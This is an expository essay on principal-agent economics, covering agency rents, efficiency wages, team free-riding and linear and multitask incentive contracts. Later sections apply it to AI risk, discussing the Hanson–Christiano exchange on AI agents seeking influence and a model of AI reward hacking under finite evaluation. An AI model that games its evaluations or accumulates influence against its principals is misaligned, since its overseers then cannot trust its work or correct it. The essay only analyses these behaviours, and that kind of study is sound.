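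Without the floor, the principal could keep the gap of 50 by paying the agent 30 after success and fining the agent 20 after failure. Average pay would be 24 − 4 = 20, exactly the cost of effort. The floor rules out the fine, so the principal has to create the whole gap with a reward.

The rent is a transfer from the principal to the agent, so it wastes no money, but the principal counts it as an expense when deciding whether to ask for work. Work adds 200 to average output and is worth doing as long as the agent's effort cost, c, is at most 200. But the principal has to pay an average of 2c to induce work, and so asks for it only if c is at most 100. If c is 150, the work doesn't get done, and the two parties together lose 50.

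Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, gives an example in which the agent also has a valuable outside option. An executive can exert effort at a cost of 10, which raises the chance of a profit of 400 from 0.5 to 0.9. The executive could get 5 elsewhere. The incentive constraint requires pay after a good result to exceed pay after a bad one by at least 25. A contract that pays 55 after a good result and takes 345 after a bad one would satisfy this constraint and leave the executive with exactly 5, but an executive with no wealth cannot hand over 345. The corporation therefore pays 25 after a good result and nothing after a bad one. The executive's net gain is 12.5, including a rent of 7.5, and the corporation still makes 337.5, compared with 195 if it accepted low effort.

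As Rasmusen observes, other executives would pass up ordinary jobs to be in line for this one. Repeating his calculation with a lower effort cost shows that the rent reaches zero while the effort cost is still positive. The bonus is 2.5 times the effort cost, and the executive's net gain is 1.25 times. At an effort cost of 4, that gain is 5, which equals the value of the outside option. Below 4, the corporation has to pay more than the incentive constraint requires to recruit the executive, so the floor no longer produces a rent.

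### Dismissal as the incentive

Many jobs pay no bonus, and people work at them to avoid being fired. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) model such jobs in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* to explain why some people cannot find work at the going wage. They conclude that some unemployment is unavoidable when employers monitor effort imperfectly.

In their model, a worker on a fixed wage either works, at an effort cost of e per year, or shirks, at no cost. The employer catches shirkers at random and dismisses them. Let q be the rate at which this happens, so that q = 1 means once a year on average. A shirker saves e per year and runs an extra risk, at rate q, of falling from employment into unemployment. Shirking doesn't pay if:

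q × (value of having the job − value of being unemployed) ≥ e

A job must therefore be worth at least e/q more to the worker than unemployment. This difference is the worker's rent, and without it the threat of dismissal would not deter shirking, because a dismissed worker would lose nothing.

To turn this into a wage, let w̄ be a person's income while unemployed, b the rate at which jobs end for reasons other than shirking, r the interest rate at which workers discount the future, and u the unemployment rate. When firms pay just enough to prevent shirking, and as many people find jobs as lose them, the no-shirking condition is:

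w = w̄ + e + (e/q)(r + b/u)

The first two terms are what a firm would pay if it could see effort. The last term is the wage premium, which grows as unemployment falls because dismissed workers then find new jobs sooner, making dismissal a weaker threat. As u approaches zero, the required premium rises without limit, so firms cannot afford full employment as long as e is above zero.

An example with invented figures illustrates how unemployment responds to the cost of effort. Suppose unemployed people get 20 a year and each employed person who works produces 51. Jobs end at a rate of 0.2 a year, the interest rate is 10%, and an employer catches a shirker once a year on average. Firms hire until the wage equals what a worker produces.

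| Cost of effort e (per year) | Wage if effort is observable | Value of having a job over unemployment | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 21 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The actual wage in the first three rows is 51, because firms compete for workers until no profit is left. When e is lower, they can hire almost everyone before the no-shirking wage reaches 51. When e is zero, the no-shirking condition becomes w = w̄. Workers paid 20 then have nothing to gain from shirking, so the firm doesn't need unemployment to keep them working. Competition for workers may still push the wage above 20, but that premium comes from scarce labour and isn't needed to prevent shirking.

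The rent would also vanish if shirkers were caught instantly, because e/q goes to zero as q grows. It therefore depends on both costly effort and slow detection.

The model explains why firms turn away outsiders who offer to do the same job for less, a puzzle Rasmusen discusses. An unemployed person would gladly take the job for slightly less than the going wage and promise to work hard. The firm doesn't believe the promise, because at the lower wage the value of the job would exceed that of unemployment by less than e/q, and the new worker would shirk.

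Workers could avoid this by posting a bond. A worker who pays e/q on joining, and forfeits it if caught shirking, has something to lose even at an ordinary wage. Rasmusen traces the idea to Becker and Stigler, and cites contractors on San Francisco's BART subway system, who had to post a bond of 100%. Most employees are too poor to do the same. Like the executive's rent, the rent in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model therefore depends on limited wealth as well as dislike of effort.

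### Free-riding in teams

In the models so far, a single agent's pay depends on that agent's results. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) considers several agents who produce a single output together, so that nobody can tell who contributed what. Each agent has a reason to free-ride by working less and benefiting from the others' efforts.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) is a set of notes that fills gaps in Holmström's proof. Border assumes that output rises with every agent's effort, that each agent cares only about pay and effort, and that agents observe total output but not each other's work. He asks whether they can divide the output among themselves so that everyone works efficiently.

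If the sharing rule is smooth, three lines of algebra give the answer. In them, s_i′ is agent i's share of an extra unit of output, m_i is the amount agent i's extra effort adds to output, and v_i′ is the marginal cost of that effort.

- Agent i chooses effort so that s_i′ × m_i = v_i′.
- Efficient effort requires m_i = v_i′.
- Both hold only if s_i′ = 1.

Every agent would have to receive all of any extra output, so a team of ten would have to hand out ten units for every extra unit it produced.

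Suppose each of ten partners chooses an effort level a between 0 and 1, which adds a to the team's output and has an effort cost of a²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, which gives a total output of 10 and a total effort cost of 5. With equal shares, each partner receives a tenth of what his extra effort produces, so he chooses an effort of 0.1. Total output is then 1, and output net of effort costs falls from 5 to 0.95.

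If effort has no cost, the second line of the algebra changes. Efficiency then requires as much effort as possible, because nobody gives up anything to produce more output. A partner with any positive share of the extra output, even a thousandth, gains from each unit of effort and loses nothing, so he works at full effort. The shares can therefore add up to one. The tie-breaking assumption matters only for a partner with no share.

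In the ten-partner team, free-riding can end even while effort still has a cost. Suppose effort a costs each partner k·a²/2. He receives a tenth of each extra unit of output and bears a marginal cost of k·a, so he chooses full effort once k is 0.1 or less. In a team of a thousand with equal shares, k would have to be 0.001 or less, so even quite small effort costs can cause free-riding in large teams.

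Where effort is costly, Holmström proposes bringing in a principal who does no work. The principal in the ten-partner case could pay each partner 1 if output reaches 10, and keep everything if it falls short. A partner who slackens then loses all his pay, so he prefers full effort, which gives him 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, provided he expects the others to do their part. The partners could not credibly make this threat to themselves, because if output came to 9.9, they would rather share it than destroy it or give it away. Holmström uses this to explain why firms whose owners are partly separate from the workers may do better than partnerships.

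His result is for risk-neutral agents. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that such a contract does not generally achieve the first-best when agents are risk-averse. He proposes a "massacre" contract, under which all agents but one are punished when output is low. The spared agent can collect what the others lose, so the team can carry out this threat without an outsider. Teams need group penalties because each agent receives less than the full value of its effort, but this shortfall does not affect effort when effort has no cost.

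### Would AI agents earn agency rents?

A disagreement between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano brought these models into the discussion of AI risk. Christiano had described a future in which people gradually lose control as AI systems pursue imperfect proxies for human goals or seek influence for its own sake. Hanson read this as a prediction that smarter AI agents would extract so much agency rent that their principals would be worse off than without them. The 2020 Alignment Forum post on the principal-agent literature examines whether economic models are evidence against this prediction.

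Christiano told the post's writers that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. AI agents could collect ordinary rents, as human agents do, and the damage would come later, when their accumulated wealth gave them more influence over the future than people have. In a comment on the post, Hanson objected to its description of his view. He said he had placed the burden of argument on anyone who claims AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied.

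The post originally claimed that imperfect monitoring and diverging interests guarantee agents some rents. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked where such rents could come from, since competing agents would underbid one another until the job paid no more than they needed. He also pointed to a standard lecture model with hidden action in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent earns no rent. The writers accepted the correction and weakened the claim from "will" to "could". One added that rents would vanish completely only under near-perfect competition between agents, which practically never exists.

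Wei Dai was right about the lecture model. The solved example above is of the same type, and its agent gets exactly the 10 it could get elsewhere, even without any competitors. But competition doesn't remove the rents that come from limited liability, and the formula for them doesn't include the number of applicants. A rival who offered to work for a bonus of 40 instead of 50 would shirk once hired, because working would raise its expected pay by only 16, less than its effort cost of 20. The principal should reject the offer for the same reason that Shapiro and Stiglitz's firms turn away cheap labour.

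In the limited-liability model, a smaller c lowers the bonus, but having more identical agents compete for the job does not. At c = 0, the bonus and the rent disappear even if there is only one agent to hire. This matters for AI because, as the post suggests, competition between AI agents might be stronger than competition between people. Running another copy of a trained system is much easier than training another person.

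However, competition can help a principal by providing a comparison. Rasmusen gives an example, based on work by Farrell, in which shareholders want a manager to investigate two production techniques but cannot tell whether he did. Investigating lowers the manager's utility by 1 unit. With Rasmusen's figures, shareholders who rely on pay alone must pay an average of 4,185 to induce him to investigate, because a good result is rare and is weak evidence that he did. If a rival firm faces the same techniques, the shareholders can threaten their manager with a severe penalty should the rival find a cheap technique that he missed, and the average payment falls to 2.72. If investigating did not lower the manager's utility, Rasmusen's pay formulas would give a flat wage of 1 with or without a rival.

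Another reply to Wei Dai explained rents by noting that a principal who knew the agent's cost of production could extract the whole surplus. It recommended pages of Laffont and Martimort's textbook on hidden knowledge, which is a different source of rent and doesn't depend on effort. Suppose a customer values a task at 150, and the only supplier's production cost is equally likely to be 20 or 60. Only the supplier knows which. An offer of 60 always gets the task done and leaves the customer 90. An offer of 20 gets it done half the time and leaves the customer 65 on average. The customer therefore offers 60, and a low-cost supplier keeps 40. The cost could be fuel or materials, so the rent exists even if nobody dislikes working.

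Scarcity is another source of rent. An agent with no close substitute can refuse a bad offer and hold out for part of what its work is worth, as a monopolist does. Wei Dai's objection is strong here, because two low-cost suppliers who each knew the other was low-cost would undercut each other until the price was close to 20. Copying an AI system could reduce this kind of rent a great deal if different companies ran the copies and competed on price, but hardly at all if one company controlled them.

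The post also warns that rents are too narrow a measure of harm. Almost all principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent might take, so they can't be used to assess accidents in which an AI system does something harmful that nobody had thought of. The economist Daniel Garrett told the writers that rents in these models are usually modest, but that the models usually leave out principals who are unaware of catastrophic actions. The modest rents are therefore little reassurance about such accidents.

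Christiano's proxies and influence-seeking would best fit another source of rent, a private benefit from acting against the principal's wishes. In the limited-liability example, suppose that effort is free but the agent gets a benefit worth 20 from shirking or doing something else entirely. The bonus must again be 50, so that the higher chance of collecting it (0.4 × 50 = 20) makes up for the lost benefit. An agent who works then gets 40 on average with no effort cost to subtract, so its rent is 40, twice what it was when effort cost 20. The rent stays at 40 no matter how many other agents with the same interests apply for the job.

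## What happens as the cost of effort shrinks towards zero

In the repairman and two-action examples, pay eventually returned to a flat wage as the cost of effort fell. A model that economists use more often seems to give the opposite result. As the cost of effort falls, the agent's pay depends more and more on output, until the agent keeps nearly all of the output. The results differ because effort had an upper limit in the earlier examples but has none in this model.

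### The linear contract without a ceiling

Suppose output is x = a + noise, where a is effort and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². Effort costs the agent c·a²/2. The principal pays the agent a fixed sum β plus αx, where the incentive share α is the agent's fraction of measured output. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) uses a more general version of this model. It considers only linear contracts because Holmstrom and Milgrom had proved in 1987 that a linear contract is best when the agent adjusts effort continuously while watching results accumulate.

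The agent's risk aversion is a number r. A risky income is worth its average minus half of r times its variance, so the contract is worth this much to the agent:

αa + β − c·a²/2 − ½·r·α²·σ²

One more unit of effort earns the agent α and costs it c·a, so it chooses a = α/c. The principal is risk-neutral and keeps a − αa − β on average. Adding the two parties' payoffs gives their joint surplus, from which β drops out because it only moves money between them. With a = α/c, the joint surplus is:

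α/c − α²/(2c) − ½·r·α²·σ²

This is highest where its slope, 1/c − α/c − r·α·σ², equals zero. The best share is therefore:

α = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

With r = 2 and σ² = 1, lowering c from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01 raises the share from 0.33 to 0.83 to 0.98, and effort from 0.33 to 8.3 to 98. As c approaches zero, the share approaches 1 and effort grows without limit.

Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret their version of the formula to mean that the share should be higher when the agent responds more to it. Raising the share by 0.01 adds 0.1 units of effort at c = 0.1 and a whole unit at c = 0.01. For a given share, the cost of the risk is ½·r·α²·σ², which doesn't depend on c. A lower c gives the principal more output for the same risk, so the principal raises the share.

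The agency cost doesn't disappear either. In the first-best, the agent gets flat pay and supplies effort of 1/c, for a surplus of 1/(2c). With hidden effort the surplus is α/(2c), which is lower by ½·r·σ²·α. Since r·σ² = 2 here, the loss equals α and rises from 0.83 to 0.98 as c falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Relative to the first-best surplus, though, it falls from 17% to 2%. The model has no solution at c = 0, because any positive share would make the agent supply unlimited effort.

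### A ceiling on useful effort

Now suppose that effort beyond 1 adds nothing to output. The agent still chooses a = α/c until effort reaches 1, so a share of α = c is enough to get full effort, a = 1. A larger share would expose the agent to more risk without raising output. With r = 2 and σ² = 1, the principal wants full effort whenever c is 0.5 or less.

| Cost factor c | Share, no ceiling | Effort, no ceiling | Agency cost, no ceiling | Share, ceiling of 1 | Agency cost, ceiling of 1 |
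|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

With the ceiling, the agent's share rises as c shrinks to 0.5, then falls to zero along with c. The agency cost falls with the square of c, as it did for the repairman. As the cost of effort approaches zero, the agent therefore receives a nearly flat wage if there is a limit to what effort can usefully do, and nearly everything if there is no limit.

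A fixed task usually has a ceiling on productive effort. Once a bookkeeper has reconciled the month's accounts correctly, reconciling them again adds nothing. In *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, Edmans and Gabaix (2011) give a reason to expect principals to want effort at the ceiling. The benefits of effort scale with the output the agent controls, while its costs, including the cost of risk, scale with the agent's wage. When output is large enough, the principal therefore wants the highest productive effort, whatever the noise. If effort costs the agent money, the slope of pay in their model equals the marginal cost of effort at the level the principal wants. In the capped example, that marginal cost is c.

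The ceiling is less plausible for open-ended work, such as looking for new drugs or better trades. It may also change. Edmans and Gabaix consider a principal who first chooses the agent's capacity, such as the size of a plant, and then writes the contract. If the ceiling is ā instead of 1, the marginal cost of effort at the ceiling is c·ā, and so is the share needed. If c falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the principal responds by setting a task ten times as large, the share stays at 0.10. It tends to zero only if c falls proportionally faster than the size of the task grows.

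Diminishing returns can also produce this result, without a hard limit. Suppose the principal's benefit is the natural logarithm of effort, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and the principal bases pay on x, a noisy measure of effort. The best α, now a rate of pay per measured unit, is the square root of c/(1 + r·c·σ²). It falls from 0.29 at c = 0.1 to 0.10 at c = 0.01, even though effort rises from 2.9 to 9.9 and keeps rising as c shrinks further. For the share to climb towards 1, the ten-thousandth unit of effort has to be worth as much as the first, which I guess is true of few jobs.

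### A very small share in place of the tie-breaking assumption

At c = 0 with a ceiling, the formula gives a share of zero, and the agent is again indifferent between working and shirking. The principal can avoid relying on the tie-breaking assumption by paying a very small share, ε. Each unit of effort then raises the agent's average pay by ε at no cost to the agent, so the agent strictly prefers full effort. The cost of the added risk is ½·r·σ²·ε². With r = 2 and σ² = 1, a share of 0.01 creates a risk cost of 0.0001, compared with an output of 1. Halving the share halves the agent's incentive to work but cuts the cost of risk to a quarter, and any positive share is enough to induce full effort when effort is costless.

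The same approach works in the earlier two-action example, where a flat wage of 100 with c = 0 gave the principal an average profit of 300 only if the indifferent agent happened to work. Suppose the principal pays 100.40 after success and 98.41 after failure. The agent still gets an average utility of 10 if it works, but 0.04 less if it shirks. Average pay rises from 100 to 100.0016, so the principal gives up only 0.0016 of the 300 profit to ensure that the agent works.

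The cost is so low because a small gamble hardly matters even to a risk-averse person. The agent's gains in good outcomes almost cancel its losses in bad ones, leaving only a small loss from the curvature of its utility. The principal recovers the average value of the share by lowering the fixed part of the pay. If limited liability prevents this, the agent keeps the whole share and the cost is proportional to ε instead of ε², but the principal can still make that cost as small as it likes.

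A small share also improves a risk-averse agent's choices between projects. Suppose one project yields 10 on average with a variance of 50, and another yields 9 for certain. An agent with r = 2 who kept all the output would value the first at 10 − 50 = −40 and choose the second. With a share of 0.01, the agent would value the first at 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.095 and the second at 0.09, and so would choose the first, as a risk-neutral principal would want.

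### Effort first, then a choice of project

In Diamond's (1995) model in *Managerial Incentives*, a manager first decides whether to exert effort, at a cost of c. A manager who does can then choose any of a range of projects at no further cost. The model is meant for large firms, where profits run into billions but pay in the millions is enough to get managers to work.

Both parties are risk-neutral, pay cannot be negative, and the job pays enough to attract the manager. The three possible outcomes are worth 0, x₂ and x₃ to the principal, and the manager receives 0, s₂ and s₃ respectively. In the example below, x₃ is the largest of the three values. Without effort, the second and third outcomes have fixed probabilities f₂ and f₃. A manager who exerts effort chooses the probability g of the second outcome, and h(g) is then the highest available probability of the third. As g rises, h(g) falls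 at an increasing rate.

If effort led to only one project, the principal would usually pay after a single outcome, the one whose probability effort multiplies the most. That is the cheapest way to reward effort. But when there are several projects, pay also affects which one the manager picks:

- The manager maximises s₂·g + s₃·h(g), and so chooses g where −h′(g) = s₂/s₃.
- The principal's average payoff before pay, x₂·g + x₃·h(g), is highest where −h′(g) = x₂/x₃.

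The two choices coincide only if s₂/s₃ = x₂/x₃, which means that pay is proportional to the principal's payoff. The size of the payments doesn't affect the choice of project, since doubling both leaves their ratio unchanged. It matters only for effort, because a manager who works must earn at least c more on average than one who doesn't. Writing s for s₂/s₃, the average pay needed is:

c × (s·g + h(g)) / (s·g + h(g) − s·f₂ − f₃)

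The principal can lower this bill by moving s away from x₂/x₃, but this makes the project worse. The saving is proportional to c, while the loss is proportional to the firm's payoffs. As c shrinks relative to x₃, the saving justifies less and less distortion, so the best s converges to x₂/x₃.

An invented example shows the convergence. Suppose the outcomes are worth 0, 50 and 100, h(g) = 0.5 − g², and without effort the middle outcome has a probability of 0.3 and the top one 0.1. Proportional pay has a ratio of 0.5.

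| Cost of effort c | Pay after 50 | Pay after 100 | Ratio | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 29.6 | 0.27 | 15.4 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 3.19 | 0.48 | 1.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

If the principal cared only about getting effort for the lowest pay, it would pay only for the top outcome, at an average of 1.25c. The manager would then ignore the middle outcome and take a project worth 50 on average, when the best one is worth 56.25. At c = 10, the principal gains by giving up a little of that difference to save on pay. At c = 0.1 it doesn't, and the payments are almost exactly proportional to the payoffs, although they are close to zero.

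When the cost of effort is close to zero, pay serves mainly to align the manager's choices with the principal's interests. Diamond claims that the shape of the best schedule converges to a straight line. This is a much stronger result than showing that a straight line costs little compared with the firm's profits, because many other schedules would also cost little in this limit.

### How much the agent controls

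The result depends on how many probabilities the manager can adjust independently. Diamond shows this by adding a fourth outcome, which gives the principal two pay ratios to set. Under what Diamond calls full dimensionality, the manager can choose the probabilities of two outcomes separately. Getting either ratio wrong then distorts one of the manager's choices, so both ratios converge to the proportional ones.

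Suppose instead that the manager controls only how risky the project is. The outcomes are worth 0, 20, 50 and 80. At the best project, a little more risk moves two units of probability away from 50 and adds one each to 20 and 80, which leaves average output unchanged. To keep the manager there, the principal only has to make pay after 50 the average of pay after 20 and pay after 80. Paying 2, 5 and 8 after 20, 50 and 80 does this, but so does paying 0, 4 and 8. The principal can choose whichever gets effort more cheaply, which might be the second if a manager who shirks usually produces 20. The best schedule therefore need not approach proportional pay, however small c becomes.

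A proof that James Mirrlees contributed to the working paper shows that, as c falls to zero, the best pay ratios approach the set of ratios that would lead the manager to the best project if effort were free. Proportional pay always belongs to that set, and it is the only member when the range of projects has full dimensionality and no kinks. Diamond's published version, *Managerial Incentives* (1998), has the same condition.

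Full dimensionality also removes the case for judging managers against their rivals. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an industry's results should affect a manager's pay if they help reveal effort, because a bad year for the whole industry is weak evidence of shirking. But a manager who can choose how closely the firm follows the industry will adjust that choice in response to such a contract.

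Suppose the industry does well half the time, and the manager gets a bonus unless the firm does badly when the industry does well. One project succeeds 60% of the time, independently of rivals. Another copies the rivals, so it succeeds only when they do, 50% of the time. The manager would miss the bonus 20% of the time with the first project and never with the second, so the manager copies the rivals. A bonus for the firm's own success would have led the manager to choose the better project. Comparing the firm with its industry can reduce what the principal spends to induce effort, but that saving shrinks as the cost of effort, c, falls, while the loss from a worse project does not. Diamond finds that in the limit the principal should ignore the industry altogether. This argument against relative pay applies only if the manager can influence how closely the firm's results track the industry's.

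### When the agent has options the principal doesn't know about

Proportional pay can also be best when the cost of effort is high. Diamond proves that proportional pay costs no more than any other schedule if the manager can take any fair gamble and buy any fair insurance, whether working or not. Suppose output ranges from 0 to 100 and averages 60 with effort and 40 without, and the manager earns a bonus only if output is exactly 50. A manager who works can hit 50 in 80% of cases by gambling between 50 and 100, and one who shirks can hit it just as often by gambling between 0 and 50. The bonus therefore gives the manager no reason to work, whereas proportional pay rewards the higher average however the manager gambles.

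Many other schedules do equally well in that model. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, assume, more realistically, that the agent can add risk but not remove it. They find that a linear contract still maximises profit when the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, and that it is the only one that does if the principal is even slightly risk-averse.

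Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, goes further and drops the assumption that the principal knows what the agent can do. The principal knows of some actions, suspects there are others, and judges each contract by the worst average profit it could lead to. Both parties are risk-neutral and the agent has limited liability. Suppose the principal knows one action with average output y and cost c, and offers a share α. The agent can get αy − c from that action, so it will choose another only if its average pay there is at least as much. Average output must then be at least y − c/α, which guarantees the principal:

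(1 − α)(y − c/α)

The best share is √(c/y), and Carroll proves that no contract of another shape gives a better guarantee. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a principal who picks a contract at random can also do no better than to pick among linear ones.

With y = 100, the share is 0.10 at c = 1 and 0.01 at c = 0.01, and the guarantee rises from 81 to 98. The share shrinks with the square root of c, more slowly than in the capped model, because the principal also protects itself against low-effort actions it hasn't thought of. At c = 0 the best contract pays nothing and guarantees 100, but only under Carroll's tie-breaking assumption. Without that assumption, a share of 1% would still guarantee 99, since any action the agent preferred to the known one must produce at least as much on average.

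This guarantee holds only if the agent gains nothing from an action except pay. A manager who receives 1% of the profits bears only 1% of the cost of a company jet, so Diamond recommends monitoring perks directly.

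## Several tasks and one measure: the Holmström–Milgrom model without effort cost

Most jobs involve several kinds of effort, and an employer can often measure only some of them. A school can test whether pupils have learned basic skills, but it has no comparable test of whether they have been taught to reason. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) use this case to ask whether schools should pay teachers by test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect whatever the tests leave out, and Holmström and Milgrom work out when that happens. The cost of effort still affects how hard the agent works, but in this model it also affects how the agent divides attention between tasks.

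### An agent with several tasks

The agent chooses a list of efforts t = (t₁, t₂, …), one for each task. These efforts give the principal an average benefit of B(t) and cost the agent C(t). Each performance measure depends on the efforts plus some noise. Pay is linear, as in the single-task model, but each measure now has its own incentive share: α₁ for the first measure, α₂ for the second, and so on, plus a fixed sum. The parties' joint surplus is:

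B(t) − C(t) − ½·r·αᵀΣα

Here r is the agent's risk aversion and Σ is a table of the variances and covariances of the noise, so αᵀΣα is the variance of the agent's pay. If the noise terms are independent, this variance is α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂² + …. The best contract maximises the joint surplus, given that the agent chooses the efforts that maximise average pay minus C(t). The principal's benefit B isn't part of what the agent maximises, so only pay and C influence what the agent does.

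Suppose a teacher spends t₁ on basic skills and t₂ on reasoning, and the school can measure only basic skills. Her cost is:

C = k·[½(t₁ − 1)² + ½(t₂ − 1)² + γ(t₁ − 1)(t₂ − 1)]

She would happily spend one unit on each, and it costs her something to depart from that. The number k sets the size of the cost, and γ, which lies between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the tasks compete. On a flat wage she chooses (1, 1). If the school pays her a share α of the test score, she works on basic skills until the marginal cost equals α, and on reasoning until the marginal cost is zero:

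- t₁ = 1 + α/[k(1 − γ²)]
- t₂ = 1 − γα/[k(1 − γ²)]

With k = 1, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.3, the teacher spends 1.4 on basic skills and 0.8 on reasoning. She cuts back on reasoning because her extra work on basic skills raises the marginal cost of teaching it, not because the school penalises it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best share for the measured task in this situation:

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

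B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on reasoning, respectively. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which effort on each task raises its own marginal cost. In the example, with B₁ = B₂ = 1, r = 2 and σ² = 1, the best share is 0.33 if the tasks are independent (γ = 0). It falls to 0.20 at γ = 0.5 and rises to 0.60 at γ = −0.5, where teaching one makes teaching the other easier. If γ = 0.5 and reasoning is worth three times as much as basic skills, the best share is −0.2, so the school should pay the teacher less when scores go up.

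Lowering the cost of effort makes this problem worse. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ equals γ for any k, so the deduction for lost reasoning stays in the formula as k shrinks, while a given reward moves more attention. At γ = 0.5, a share of 0.3 takes 0.2 units away from reasoning when k = 1, 0.4 when k = 0.5, and the whole unit when k = 0.2. When γ = 0, the same share takes nothing away from reasoning, however small k becomes, so the diversion comes from competition between the tasks.

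### A flat wage when an important task has no measure

The rest of the article mostly assumes that cost depends only on total attention, so an hour on any task costs the agent the same. One of its examples is a contractor remodelling a house. Delays are common and can be very disruptive, but homeowners seldom write a punctuality bonus into the contract, while clients of commercial builders often do. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that this is because homeowners find it harder to measure the rest of the job, such as courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice.

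Section 3 of the article drops the assumption, made in most earlier models, that all work is unpleasant. Like the worker who would rather do something than sit idle, the contractor on a flat wage supplies t̄ units of attention, the point where the marginal cost reaches zero. He is indifferent about how to divide them, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. The same tie-breaking assumption as before now determines how he divides his attention across the whole job.

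The proof that a flat wage is best compares that wage with the alternatives, assuming that the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured part of the work.

- With no bonus, the contractor splits t̄ as the homeowner likes and bears no risk.
- With any bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed earns something and an hour spent on anything else earns nothing. He puts all his attention into speed, and the job is worthless.
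- With a penalty for punctuality, he spends no time on speed and works less in total.

The flat wage is best even if the contractor is risk-neutral, but only because t̄ is above zero. If all work were unpleasant, he would do nothing on a flat wage, and a bonus would produce only the worthless version of the job. This well-known explanation of fixed wages relies on the agent supplying a useful amount of effort without a bonus. A single-task model can ignore such effort, but Holmstrom and Milgrom point out in a footnote that it can matter a great deal when there are several tasks.

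The result is weaker if the unmeasured task is valuable but not essential. Suppose B = 2√t₁ + 2√t₂, the cost of effort is ½k(t₁ + t₂ − 2)², and the agent is risk-neutral. Under a flat wage, the agent chooses t₁ = t₂ = 1 and the surplus is 4. If the principal rewards t₁, the highest possible surplus is 3.05 when k = 1, but 4.10 when k = 0.1. With k = 0.1, the cost of extra effort is so low that the agent puts about 6 units into the measured task, which more than makes up for abandoning the other.

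Prendergast (1999) draws on this literature to predict that workers in complex jobs will usually receive no explicit performance pay, because these jobs give them so many ways to shift effort between tasks.

### No cost, but limited attention

Holmstrom and Milgrom remark that if B = −C, the principal and the agent have the same objective, and setting every incentive share to zero achieves the first-best. Such an agent enjoys exactly what benefits the principal. If C = 0, a flat wage also achieves the first-best, but only under the tie-breaking assumption.

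For B to have a maximum, effort must have some limit. Suppose the agent has 2 units of attention, or computation if it is software, to divide between two tasks. This is Holmström's 1979 case of free effort up to a ceiling, except that two tasks now share the ceiling. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) observes that principal-agent models often use the cost of actions to represent an agent's limitations. A fixed budget represents such a limitation without assuming that the agent dislikes work.

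With B = 2√t₁ + 2√t₂, each further unit of effort on a task adds less than the one before. The best split is therefore (1, 1), which is worth 4, and a flat wage achieves it given the tie-breaking assumption. If the principal instead pays the agent a share α of t₁ alone, moving a unit of effort to the other task would lose the agent α without reducing any cost of effort. The agent therefore puts both units into the measured task, and the principal's benefit falls to 2√2, or about 2.83.

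A share of 0.001 does this as surely as a share of 1. In the single-task model, a very small share could replace the tie-breaking assumption at little cost to the principal. Here it reduces the value by nearly a third, and the principal can't balance it with a matching share on the other task because that task has no measure.

The B = −C agent shifts much less toward the measured task. Given the same budget and a share of 0.1 on that task, it moves only from (1, 1) to about (1.1, 0.9), because it values what it loses with each unit it takes from the other task. On a flat wage, the two agents would have behaved identically.

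This distortion arises only when the tasks compete for scarce attention. If each task had its own non-transferable unit of attention, rewarding t₁ would not reduce effort on t₂, and the principal would still get 4. A larger shared budget does not by itself reduce the percentage loss. With 8 units, the best split is worth 8 and the one-sided split 5.66, so the principal still loses 29%. A larger budget does help if the measure stops rising at some point. If the agent earns nothing for effort on the measured task beyond 1.5 units, even the original budget leaves 0.5 for the other task, and the principal gets 3.86.

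Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a model of this kind to AI systems. Their agent has finite resources and no dislike of using them. It behaves as though it gave a weight λ to its evaluation and 1 − λ to the principal's own objective. They prove that when λ is strictly between 0 and 1, the agent puts too little into qualities that the evaluation misses, at least when the returns to effort are alike across qualities. With the square-root benefits above, and an evaluation that values the measured task correctly, their model gives these splits:

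| Weight on the evaluation (λ) | Effort on measured task | Effort on unmeasured task | Value to principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 3.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 3.79 |
| 0.9 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 3.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.83 |

The shift is gradual because the agent still cares somewhat about the unmeasured task, and each further unit of effort withdrawn from that task does more harm than the last. A separate, smoothly rising cost for each task has a similar effect, as in the teacher example. Without either that concern or such costs, the agent goes straight to the bottom row. Wang and Huang call reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wanted) a structural equilibrium rather than a correctable bug. Their theorem makes some distortion unavoidable, but the size of the distortion depends on λ, which the theorem does not specify. At λ = 0.1, the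 principal loses less than 0.2% of the value.

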